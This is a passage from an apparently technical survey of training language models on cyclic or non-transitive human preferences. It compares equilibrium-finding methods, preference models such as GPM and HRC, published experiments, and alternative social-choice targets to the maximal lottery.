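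EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines this idea with the penalty:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η (Pπ_t)(y)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η (Pπ_{t+1/2})(y)).

With exact win probabilities, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium after T steps is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. This geometric rate is much faster in the long run than Nash-MD's 1/T. The theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. For three responses and τ = 0.1, η can be at most 0.14, and at that step size the bound halves every 49 steps. A language model has so many possible responses that the permitted step is too small for the bound to be of practical use.

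EGPO can also approximate the maximal lottery if the penalty τ is small enough. To guarantee a win rate of at least 49% against every response, the theorem uses a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.02/(4 log n) for n responses, which is about 0.0046 when n = 3. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gap. Cai and colleagues object that such guarantees require the developer to choose the penalty for a target accuracy in advance, and that they cover only the end of the run. They point out that a developer who accepts these limits could simply run an averaging method and return the average at the last step.

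Zhou and colleagues implement both steps with a variant of online IPO. The method compares two responses, y and y', with a third, drawn from the current policy for the trial step and from the trial policy for the real one. Each step takes a single gradient step, which avoids the inner optimisation that many other methods only approximate. The variant matches the two steps exactly only if y and y' are drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Most of those would be meaningless text, so Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model at a high temperature for more varied output. Each update needs two gradient steps, and the reference implementation spends substantial time moving optimiser data in and out of memory.

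*Optimistic* methods skip the trial step by assuming that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the most recent win probabilities twice, so it needs only one new measurement per step. Its average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. The last policy also converges, and does so at a geometric rate if the equilibrium is unique, as it is for the five annotators. However, the constant in that rate depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues cite a recent proof that no bound holds for all games, so the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly.

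Koriyama and Liang analyse another form of look-ahead, in which the opponent is a full best reply to the current policy. The new policy is a best reply to that opponent, with an extra penalty for moving away from the current policy. They prove that the method converges at a geometric rate that depends only on the cyclic part of the payoff, which no set of rewards can explain. For the five annotators with τ = 0.1, the divergence falls by at least 26% per step, compared with 10% if the bound used the largest payoff. If the payoff is exactly a difference of rewards, one step reaches the equilibrium. The extra penalty is unnecessary when the cyclic part is small relative to τ, which here means τ above about 0.17. When the penalty is needed, the method requires sampling from a geometric mixture, as Nash-MD does.

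### Turning the average into the last policy

Cai and colleagues found a general way to convert a guarantee for the average policy into one for the last policy. Their reduction, A2L, runs a no-regret algorithm in the background but plays the running average π̄_t of that algorithm's policies. The background algorithm needs to know the win probabilities against its own policy π_t, which nobody played. Because win probabilities are linear in the opponent's policy, the reduction can recover them:

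Pπ_t = t Pπ̄_t − (t − 1) Pπ̄_{t−1}.

If the background algorithm is multiplicative weights with η = 10, its first policy in the five-annotator example is the even split, against which A wins with probability 0.433. Its second policy is 15% A, 29% B and 56% C. The reduction plays the average of the two, against which A wins with probability 0.397. A's chance of winning against the second policy alone is therefore 2 × 0.397 − 0.433 = 0.36. With this probability recovered, the background algorithm updates as it would on its own, while the reduction always plays the average of its policies so far.

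When optimistic multiplicative weights runs in the background, the last policy's error after T steps is proportional to (log n)/T, where n is the number of responses. For three responses, about 440 steps are enough to ensure that no change of policy gains more than 0.01. The guarantee holds at every step, so a developer does not need to fix the length of the run in advance.

This does not solve the storage problem for language models, since the running average must still be represented. The reduction also requires payoffs that are linear in each player's policy, so it does not apply directly to the game with a KL penalty. The formula also multiplies errors in estimated win probabilities by t. At step 100, errors of 0.01 in the two averages can produce an error of almost 2 in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. When players observe only the outcomes of their sampled actions, Cai and colleagues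 prove a rate of roughly T^(−1/5), so halving the error takes about 32 times as many samples.

### Comparing the methods

The rates in the table assume exact win probabilities. "Lottery" means a maximal lottery.

| Method | Target | Policy that converges | Rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO (Swamy and colleagues) | Lottery | Average | 1/√T | Storing past policies |
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | Regularised equilibrium | Last | 1/T | Sampling from a geometric mixture |
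| Online IPO (Calandriello and colleagues) | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Geometric if the penalty is strong enough | New comparisons from the current policy |
| Proximal point, fixed reference kept (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Geometric in outer steps | Inner training loop and a third model |
| Proximal point, reference replaced | Lottery | Last | Asymptotic | Solving a penalised game at each outer step |
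| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Regularised equilibrium, or near the lottery if τ is tiny | Last | Geometric, or about 1/ε steps for the lottery | Two gradient steps and near-uniform sampling |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Lottery | Average, and last without a uniform rate | 1/T for the average | Keeping the previous win probabilities |
| A2L (Cai and colleagues) | Lottery | Last | 1/T | Representing the running average |

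### Networks, samples and estimated preferences

Most of these rates do not carry over to neural networks, in which all responses share the same weights. The gradients of online IPO and regularised self-play are still equal in this setting. The convergence results of Tiapkin and colleagues also allow shared weights, but they assume a finite set of responses and a network whose gradient remains informative until the policy is nearly optimal. Nobody has verified the second assumption for a large language model.

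Sampling noise weakens the guarantees. Zhou and colleagues show that it doesn't change EGPO's geometric rate but keeps the divergence from falling below 4σ² log(3n)/τ, where σ² measures the noise in each estimated win probability. If every estimate averages k independent comparisons, σ² is at most 1/(4k). With three responses and τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a floor no higher than 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response in each half-step. Zhou and colleagues found no comparable noise analysis for Nash-MD or MPO.

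Tiapkin and colleagues remove the floor by increasing the number of comparisons per update as training proceeds. For a single prompt, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. For a network that handles many prompts, their general bound is 1/ε⁴, so a tenfold smaller error can require 10,000 times as many comparisons.

An inaccurate preference model makes the algorithm solve the wrong game, and none of these theorems corrects that. If every estimated probability is within δ of the true one, the lottery for the estimated game still wins at least 1/2 − δ of the time against any response. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of the five annotators prefer C to A, when 80% do. The estimated lottery is 25% A, 50% B and 25% C, and it wins 47.5% of the time against C. But the error must stay within δ for every pair of responses that matters, including responses unlike those in the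 preference model's training data. Faster convergence does not reduce that error.

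## What happened when models were trained on cyclic preferences?

In experiments on artificial cycles, reward-based training tends to settle on one arbitrary response, while self-play produces the right mixture of responses, at least when averaged over the run. On ordinary language tasks, methods designed for cycles sometimes score higher than reward-based ones, but little of the gain can be credited to handling cycles.

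### Three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. They used the pretrained version, without instruction tuning, and one fixed prompt that offered red, blue and green. To create the training data, they repeatedly drew two colours, picked a random voter from an imaginary population, and recorded which colour that voter preferred. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons.

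One copy of the model served as the reward model, and a second copy was trained on its scores with PPO. A third copy was trained with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. SPO uses win rates as rewards, and in this experiment they came directly from the percentages in the dataset, so the experiment did not test a learned preference model.

| Population | Reward-based policy | Self-play policy |
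|---|---|---|
| Two voters rank red ≻ green ≻ blue, three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

In the first two rows, adding green makes the reward-based policy switch from blue to red, which confirms the Borda prediction for these voters. In the third row, the three colours are equally popular, and the choice of green in that run was due to chance.

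The even split in the third row is harder to explain, because the theory predicts balance only for the average of the self-play policies. The third row may show that average, since the pseudocode for SPO returns an even mixture of the policies from every iteration.

Another possible explanation is the training settings. Both methods were trained without a KL penalty, but self-play had an increased entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability evenly. Up to a constant, this bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. In a symmetric cycle, the maximal lottery is also uniform over the colours, so the bonus stabilises training without shifting the solution away from the maximal lottery.

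Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not give the size of the bonus, but it was probably small. If the policy in the first row had settled at a regularised equilibrium with at least 95% blue, τ would have been below about 0.03. Even a τ of 0.03 stabilises multiplicative updates near the even split in this cycle if the step size η is below about 6.

They also drew 10% of every training batch uniformly from the three colour words, so that a colour would still appear in training if the policy stopped sampling it.

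The reward-based policy was trained without the penalty or the bonus, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods. With about 680 labels per pair, sampling noise alone gives the gap between two fitted rewards a standard deviation of about 0.06. Without a penalty or bonus, training eventually gives one colour all the probability, however small the gap. With τ = 0.03, a gap of 0.06 would make one colour about seven times as likely as another, so the policy would probably still have been lopsided, but less so.

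A symmetric cycle is also a weak test of whether training finds the maximal lottery, because anything that pushes the policy towards an even split would produce the same result. The five annotators' preferences would be a better test, because their maximal lottery assigns B a probability of 60%, so an even split would clearly be wrong.

### A different optimiser

*EGGROLL-IPO*, by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues, tested cyclic preferences with evolution strategies. These methods train a model by scoring randomly altered copies of it and moving its weights towards the copies that score well. EGGROLL, a version for large models, needs only one number, the fitness, from each worker, so many people could contribute their computing power and preferences to one shared model.

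Lamerton and colleagues compared two kinds of fitness with the same optimiser. One used the online IPO loss, and the other used a plain score of +1 or −1 for each preference. The IPO version performed better in three controlled experiments, which covered cyclic preferences, the addition of an irrelevant option, and convergence on whole sequences of text.

They argue that the plain score fails because simple aggregation amounts to Borda scoring. This is true when the opponents come from a fixed distribution. If the opponents come from the current policy, the average of the plain scores is the ordinary self-play payoff, and IPO mainly adds the KL penalty. The advantage could then come from the penalty's stabilising effect. The penalty also moves the target away from the maximal lottery.

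### A three-option game and a simulated robot

Swamy and colleagues tested unequal cycles on a simple problem with three options and no prompt. They imagined three groups of people, each with an opinion on only one pair of options, as in the example from Munos and colleagues. Changing the group sizes therefore changes the maximal lottery in a known way.

In one experiment, a small neural network was trained through self-play with PPO for 50 million steps. Across a range of group sizes, its average choice over the whole run matched the maximal lottery almost exactly. The convergence theorem also covers this average. A policy that cycled around the lottery throughout the run could have produced the same average.

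The reward-based version usually chose a single option, even with two advantages over ordinary RLHF. Its reward model was updated on new comparisons after every 16 policy updates, and its entropy bonus was 100 times as large as the one for self-play. A reward model that is updated often enough can in principle follow the changing policy and behave like self-play, but more frequent updates made training unstable. Less frequent updates or a smaller bonus made the policy settle too early on an arbitrary option.

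The circling is visible in their second experiment on cycles, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks on a flat surface. The preference between two runs depends on where the robot finishes. A run loses to one that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of its own endpoint, so the preferences go all the way round the circle. Direction has a weight of 0.7 in the preference, and distance from the centre, rewarded up to 10 units, has a weight of 0.3.

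By symmetry, the maximal lottery should choose all directions equally often and keep away from the centre. The robot did this only on average over training. With all ten random seeds, its finishing point moved repeatedly round a circle with a radius of about 10 as training went on. A developer who stopped training at any point and kept the latest policy would therefore have had a robot that mostly walked in one direction.

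Swamy and colleagues also tested preferences without cycles and found that self-play can still outperform a reward model. When the preferred run was the one with more reward, self-play matched or improved on the reward-based method. When they flipped some of the preferences at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, possibly because a reward model averages out some of the noise. Self-play did better when the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the total in the last quarter of the run below a limit. The reward model could not easily express this rule because it scored each moment separately.

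### Preference models that can represent a cycle

These experiments used known preferences, but a developer usually has to learn them from data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests whether the General Preference Model (GPM), which represents each response as a vector, can learn the four sets of cycles built from UltraFeedback. The GPM correctly predicted the preference for every test pair from these sets, none of which were in the training data. A Bradley–Terry reward model was right on 61.6% to 62.9% of pairs in three of the sets and 50% in the fourth.

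The conference abstract describes a reward model on such data as behaving like a random guess, which fits only the fourth set. A ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the best possible accuracy is 67%. The reward model came fairly close to that on the other three sets. The GPM's perfect score shows that it can learn cycles created by a fixed rule, but not how well it would recognise cycles in ordinary human judgements.

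In their work on the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, Huang and colleagues study a harder case, in which a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle. A GPM with two-dimensional vectors cannot represent this, because each response beats only those whose vectors lie within the next half-turn. The vectors of a cycle's members spread all the way round the circle, so no single response can beat them all.

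The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward to the vectors:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + c(y, y').

Here s is the log-odds that y beats y', and c is the cyclic part, computed from the two vectors. If the fourth response has a high enough reward, it beats the others whatever the value of c.

Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed vector length, a GPM fails on some cycles, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. Their own four-dimensional construction avoids the problem by placing the whole cycle in one plane and using a second plane for the response that beats the cycle. HRC's advantage over a larger GPM is therefore that it may be easier to train.

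Their synthetic experiment supports this. It used four responses, which form six pairs, three inside the cycle and three involving the dominant response. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was dominant, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The two-dimensional GPM never learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and reached a higher final accuracy.

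The differences are smaller on ordinary data. The next table compares models trained on about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. RewardBench tests whether a model scores a preferred response above a rejected one, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it picks the best of four. Each score is the best average among the vector sizes tested.

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
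|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, original GPM study | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, retrained by Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The GPM's lead over the Bradley–Terry baseline on RewardBench fell from 7.4 points to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained the models, mainly because their baseline scored higher. Neither benchmark tests cycles, since almost every question has a response that should win. A higher score may only mean that the GPM's extra parameters helped it predict consistent preferences.

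If the cyclic part of HRC contained only cycles, its vectors should average to zero. In the version trained on Gemma 2B, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is direct evidence that the vectors also captured some of the consistent ranking. Huang and colleagues accept that this may have happened.

### Do these models improve ordinary language tasks?

Early tests of equilibrium methods used summarisation tasks. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Munos and colleagues found that Nash-MD produced better summaries than their RLHF baseline, and Calandriello and colleagues found the same for online IPO. Both studies used PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge. In the Munos study, the pairwise preference models also agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, which could explain some of the improvement even if the preferences contained no cycles.

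A cleaner test keeps the self-play algorithm fixed and changes only the preference model. The game can contain cycles with a GPM but not with a Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and Huang and colleagues both ran this test by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts. Both used Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which trains in rounds on the win rates of sampled responses.

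The next table gives their results after three rounds on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The two rows with GPT-4-Turbo as judge come from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and the other two from Huang and colleagues. Each pair of figures lists the Bradley–Terry result first, then the GPM result.

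| Judge | Size of preference model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2B | 42.1, 45.6 | 40.0, 36.1 | 2,136, 2,498 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8B | 40.9, 41.6 | 42.6, 39.5 | 1,948, 2,385 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2B | 41.8, 43.2 | 40.1, 40.3 | 2,049, 2,168 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8B | 44.0, 45.4 | 40.6, 41.1 | 2,165, 2,210 |

The GPM always has the higher raw win rate and the longer answers. After the correction for length, it is three to four points worse in the first study and less than one point better in the second. If each prompt counted as a win or a loss, a win rate of 40% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences in the second study could easily be due to chance. General Preference Optimization, a variant that uses log-odds instead of win probabilities as the payoff, gave the same pattern.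 Its answers grew to 3,249 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter GPM, compared with 1,969 with the reward model.

With the smaller of the two preference models, self-play on HRC reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.0%, compared with 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger model, both reached 40.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, HRC led by 2.7 points with the smaller model and 0.9 points with the larger one.

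The highest scores came from *dynamic self-play*, which changes the balance between the two parts of HRC from round to round. In round t, it multiplies the reward part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. Huang and colleagues use λ = 1 and train for three rounds, which gives these weights:

| Round | Weight on the reward part | Weight on the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
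| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and less than a third of the reward part's weight in the last. With the larger preference model, this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant equal weights. The reverse schedule, which starts with only the cyclic part, reached 38.7%.

Huang and colleagues interpret this as a reason to teach the consistent ranking first and the cycles later. But three rounds are too few to test whether teaching the cycles later helps, and the results fit equally well with the cyclic part contributing little. Equal weights also gave the highest raw win rate of the three, at 46.3%.

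The gain from the full method carried over to a larger model. With preference models trained on Gemma 2B, HRC with dynamic self-play raised the length-controlled win rate of Gemma-2-9B from 38.4% to 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO. This comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, so it doesn't show which caused the larger gain.

The AI judges seem reasonably reliable for such comparisons. Huang and colleagues had one person judge 500 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with that person on 442 of them. Three OpenAI judges also ranked the methods in the same order. The benchmarks themselves are a larger problem because they do not separate prompts with cyclic preferences from the rest. They also compare every method with a single fixed model, while the maximal lottery does not aim for the highest win rate against any particular opponent.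 A method could therefore handle cycles perfectly without scoring any higher on these benchmarks.

### Comparisons within a group as the reward

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a response's reward is its win rate against the rest of the group, GRPO becomes a form of self-play.

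*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related reward. A GPM compares eight responses to each prompt in three separate planes, and the method averages each response's score against the other seven in each plane. These scores are parts of the log-odds, not win rates. The method then puts the three averages on the same scale and adds them, with weights that depend on the prompt. If one plane starts to dominate the differences between responses, the method reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

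One experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the new method with GRPO, which used a Bradley–Terry reward model the same size as the new method's preference model. Both of these models were trained on Skywork data. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.5% for the new method and 41.9% for GRPO, a much larger gap than in the SPPO comparisons. The new method's answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893. It led by smaller amounts on three other benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where it scored 8.33 out of 10 against 7.69.

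Versions of the method with parts removed help to explain the gap:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward with GRPO | 41.9% |
| GPM with one plane | 44.2% |
| GPM with three planes, without drift control | 52.8% |
| GPM with three planes, full method | 56.5% |

Umer and colleagues describe the version with one plane as equivalent to a single reward, because each response gets one average score. The comparisons behind that score can still form a cycle, since one plane can represent rock-paper-scissors. Yet this version gained only 2.3 of the 14.6 points. More planes can represent more complicated cycles, but they also separate aspects of quality. Umer and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to this separation, which stops the model from exploiting one aspect, such as length, at the expense of the others. When they scaled all three planes together instead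 of separately, the win rate fell by about 4 points and the average length rose to 2,104 tokens.

The method is not designed to find the maximal lottery either. Adding separately scaled scores changes the payoff, which can change the equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, all responses in the mixture have almost the same win rate, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. With a single plane, average scores of −0.001, 0 and 0.001 produce the same rewards as −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The updates therefore do not shrink as the policy approaches its target, and sampling noise can push it away again. Umer and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for the drift control and warn that badly chosen settings could make it oscillate.

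## Is the maximal lottery the right target?

The maximal lottery suits a developer who has only pairwise comparisons from a mixed population and wants one policy that no other policy would beat, on average, in majority votes. A developer would need a different target to maximize average satisfaction, give each group a voice in proportion to its size, or give each person the best answer for them. For the five annotators, whose maximal lottery is 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, these aims lead to different policies.

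### Strength of preference

Majority comparisons count a mild preference as much as a strong one. Suppose the two annotators who rank C first find A and B worthless, while the other three barely care which one they get. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, always returning C gives an average of 0.4, while the lottery, which returns C a fifth of the time, gives 0.08.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large this loss can get. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). When β is high, users nearly always pick the response they value more. Each user makes one comparison, and the number of users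 is unlimited.

Under these assumptions the maximal lottery has a distortion of

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

and no method can guarantee a lower figure when the list of responses is long. If users pick a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34.

The upper bound follows from replacing the curve σ with straight lines. Let L = 1/4 be its slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope between 0 and β. For any user and any two responses,

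σ(β(u(y) − u(z))) − 1/2 ≤ β[L u(y) − ℓ u(z)].

We now average over users, with y drawn from the lottery and z the response with the highest average utility. The left side is at least zero because the lottery wins at least half the time against every response. The average utility of z is therefore at most L/ℓ times the lottery's, and L/ℓ is the formula above.

The lower bound comes from populations in which comparisons don't reveal the best response. Suppose 18.7% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every comparison splits 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others 0.08, but a can't be identified from the comparison data.

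Reward maximisation has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the distortion of reward maximisation is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above, or 5.5 when β is 4.6. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose that 4% of users value b at 1 and the other responses at 0, and that 96% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Response a has five times the average utility of b and wins 70% of direct comparisons with it. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (4.9% of the time against 4.6%), because 4% of users strongly prefer b. If nearly all recorded comparisons involve c, the reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy also almost never produces c, the limit restricts the trained policy to a and b, and it picks b. The preference game compares a and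 b directly and picks a.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the source of the comparisons and the reference policy. When the comparisons come from the reference policy, reward maximisation with clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards, has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who collects comparisons this way therefore gains much less, in the worst case, from switching to a maximal lottery.

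The optimality result also depends on noisy choices. Users who are nearly indifferent choose almost at random, so win rates carry some information about strength of preference. As choices become deterministic, β goes to infinity and so does the bound. If the five annotators always follow their rankings, the worst-case loss factor of a mixture is one divided by its smallest share, since the only people who care might be those whose favourite has that share. This factor is 5 for the maximal lottery, 3 for an even split and over 200 for the DPO policy with τ = 0.1.

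Collecting better data would help more than choosing a better aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one is enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population. The time an annotator takes to choose also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

### The case for the Borda winner

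Two annotators rank C first, two rank it second and one ranks it last. Two also rank B first, but only one ranks it second and two rank it last. If a first choice is worth the same to everyone, and likewise a second and a last choice, C has the highest average utility whatever those three values are. With values of 1, 0.5 and 0, C averages 0.6, while both B and the maximal lottery average 0.5. Three annotators prefer B to C, but two of them rank C second, whereas the two who rank C first both rank B last.

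This is a strong argument in the case of these five people, and a defender of the maximal lottery can answer it only by questioning the assumption. A second place matters little to someone who likes only one response, and we can't identify such people from the rankings. A response's rank also depends on what else is on the list, as the eight paraphrases of B showed. A developer's list is usually whatever a model happened to generate, unlike the fixed set of candidates on an election ballot.

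### Should the mixture mirror the population?

The annotators' first choices split 20% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C, but the maximal lottery chooses B with probability 60% and C with probability 20%. When there are only two responses and the annotators split 51–49, it never chooses the one that the smaller group prefers.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose *population-proportional alignment* to prevent this. Each response's probability, divided by the share of people who rank it first, must not fall below some positive bound. A bound of one means exact proportionality. Neither the maximal lottery nor the Borda rule guarantees any positive bound. Kim and colleagues also want to limit how over-represented a group can become by misreporting its preferences, depending on the group's size.

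Picking a random person's favourite achieves exact proportionality, but pairwise data do not always reveal people's first choices. Every comparison is a tie if half the population ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and half ranks C ≻ B ≻ A, and also if half ranks B ≻ A ≻ C and half ranks C ≻ A ≻ B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from those. One constraint is that a response's first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest win rate, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it in every comparison. For the five annotators, the lowest win rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These add up to exactly one, as the shares must, so the first-choice shares must be 20%, 40% and 40%. With longer lists, the limits are usually looser.

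The case against proportionality is that it allocates answers without regard to who receives them. If 80% of users want y and 20% want z, always returning y satisfies 80% of them. A proportional mixture satisfies only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, because it often gives users the answer they don't want. Proportionality also depends only on first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second can go unused, while a harmful response that 1% of people rank first is returned 1% of the time.

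A mixed policy makes more sense when the whole body of output matters, for example when one model writes thousands of stories or summaries of a public debate. Readers then see the mixture itself, and a model that always expresses the view held by 51% of people misrepresents the debate.

Kim and colleagues also object that a tiny change in opinion can flip the lottery from one response to the other. The KL penalty softens this in practice. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium for a 51–49 split returns the majority's choice 52.5% of the time. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues offer a version of their method with a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner.

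### Near-duplicate responses

The maximal lottery's protection against exact copies does not extend to near-copies. Suppose y beats z by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always returns y. If we add a paraphrase y' that beats y by 50.1% to 49.9% but loses to z by the same margin, the three responses form a symmetric cycle. The probability of z then rises from zero to one third, even though each of the paraphrase's win rates is within 0.2 percentage points of the original's.

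The jump requires a near-tie with a different response, because a close enough paraphrase can move the other shares only slightly when the original lottery is unique. In the five-annotator example, suppose a paraphrase of B wins 39% of the time against A, 61% against C and 51% against B. It replaces B in the lottery, and the shares become 21% for A, 58% for the paraphrase and 21% for C. But near-ties are common among AI responses, so the problem could arise often. If users like y and z almost equally, a switch between them lowers average satisfaction only slightly, though it can still matter if the two responses give opposite advice.

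Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of Bradley–Terry training that corrects for near-duplicate responses. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so eight paraphrases of B together get roughly the weight that B would have had alone. This makes the learned rewards stable under small changes, but someone has to choose the measure of distance. A measure based on wording may treat two medical answers as near-duplicates even when a single "not" gives them very different meanings.

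### Is a worst-case opponent too pessimistic?

The maximal lottery prepares for an opponent who picks the most damaging response. Koriyama and Liang call this approach intrinsically pessimistic and question whether it is the right objective for a model that no adversary is trying to beat. Their alternative imagines someone revising a response again and again. From the current response x, the next response is y with probability proportional to

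π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more judges prefer y to x. This defines a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The target is the chain's *stationary distribution*, the mixture that one more revision leaves unchanged.

For the five annotators, let the reference policy be uniform and U the log-odds that a judge prefers y to x. The revision probabilities are then:

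| Current response | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 12% | 71% |
| B | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| C | 9% | 55% | 36% |

The stationary distribution is about 25% A, 36% B and 39% C. Starting from an even split, one revision gives 25%, 33% and 43%, and a second gives 24%, 36% and 40%, which is close to the stationary distribution. Koriyama and Liang prove more generally that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first revision nearly reproduces a reward-based policy and the second adds the main correction for the cycle.

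The chain's shares depend on U. With U = P − 1/2, they are 31%, 34% and 35%, almost the same as in the regularised equilibrium with τ = 1. The two targets diverge as the weight on preferences grows. Multiplying U by a large constant makes the chain move from A to C, from C to B and from B to A almost every time, so it spends about a third of its time on each, regardless of the size of the majorities. The regularised equilibrium instead approaches the maximal lottery as τ shrinks.

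The chain is easy to run because it doesn't require computing an equilibrium, but its target lacks the main guarantees. With log-odds, the mixture wins only 46% of the time against C. If y and z are the only responses and 60% of people prefer y, the chain returns y 60% of the time, even though y is the Condorcet winner.

The opponent in the preference game is also a mathematical device that lets the proof of the distortion bound cover the best response without knowing which one that is. It isn't a prediction of the competition the model will face. Preparing for the worst-case opponent is wasteful when the developer knows what the model will be compared with. A company that wants users to prefer its model to a particular rival should train a best reply to that rival, as IPO does with its fixed competitor.

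### Letting a second response follow the first

People often ask a model to try again, and the second attempt can take the first into account. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) models this as a game in which a *leader* gives a response and a *follower* sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader chooses responses that are hard to improve on. Without a KL penalty, the game always has a solution in which neither player randomises.

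For the five annotators, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader maximizes its worst-case win rate, which is 20% for A and 40% for both B and C, so it can return either B or C.

The leader's rule is also a natural choice for a risk-averse developer, because it is based on the response a user actually receives rather than the average over a mixture. If an opponent could see the lottery's draw before replying, the lottery would win 36% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4), compared with 40% for always returning B or always returning C.

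Pásztor and colleagues point out that a follower also helps a single user who keeps asking until their favourite answer appears. In a symmetric cycle, three independent draws from the maximal lottery include that favourite 70% of the time, while one answer from the leader and two from the follower always include it. The next table gives the same calculation for an annotator chosen at random from the five.

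| Responses seen | Lottery, independent draws | Lottery, no repeats | Leader starts with B | Leader starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from not repeating a response, and a developer could add that rule to any policy. The follower is also trained on the preferences of the whole population, so after B it offers A, which most people prefer to B. But among the users who rejected B, more have C as their favourite than A.

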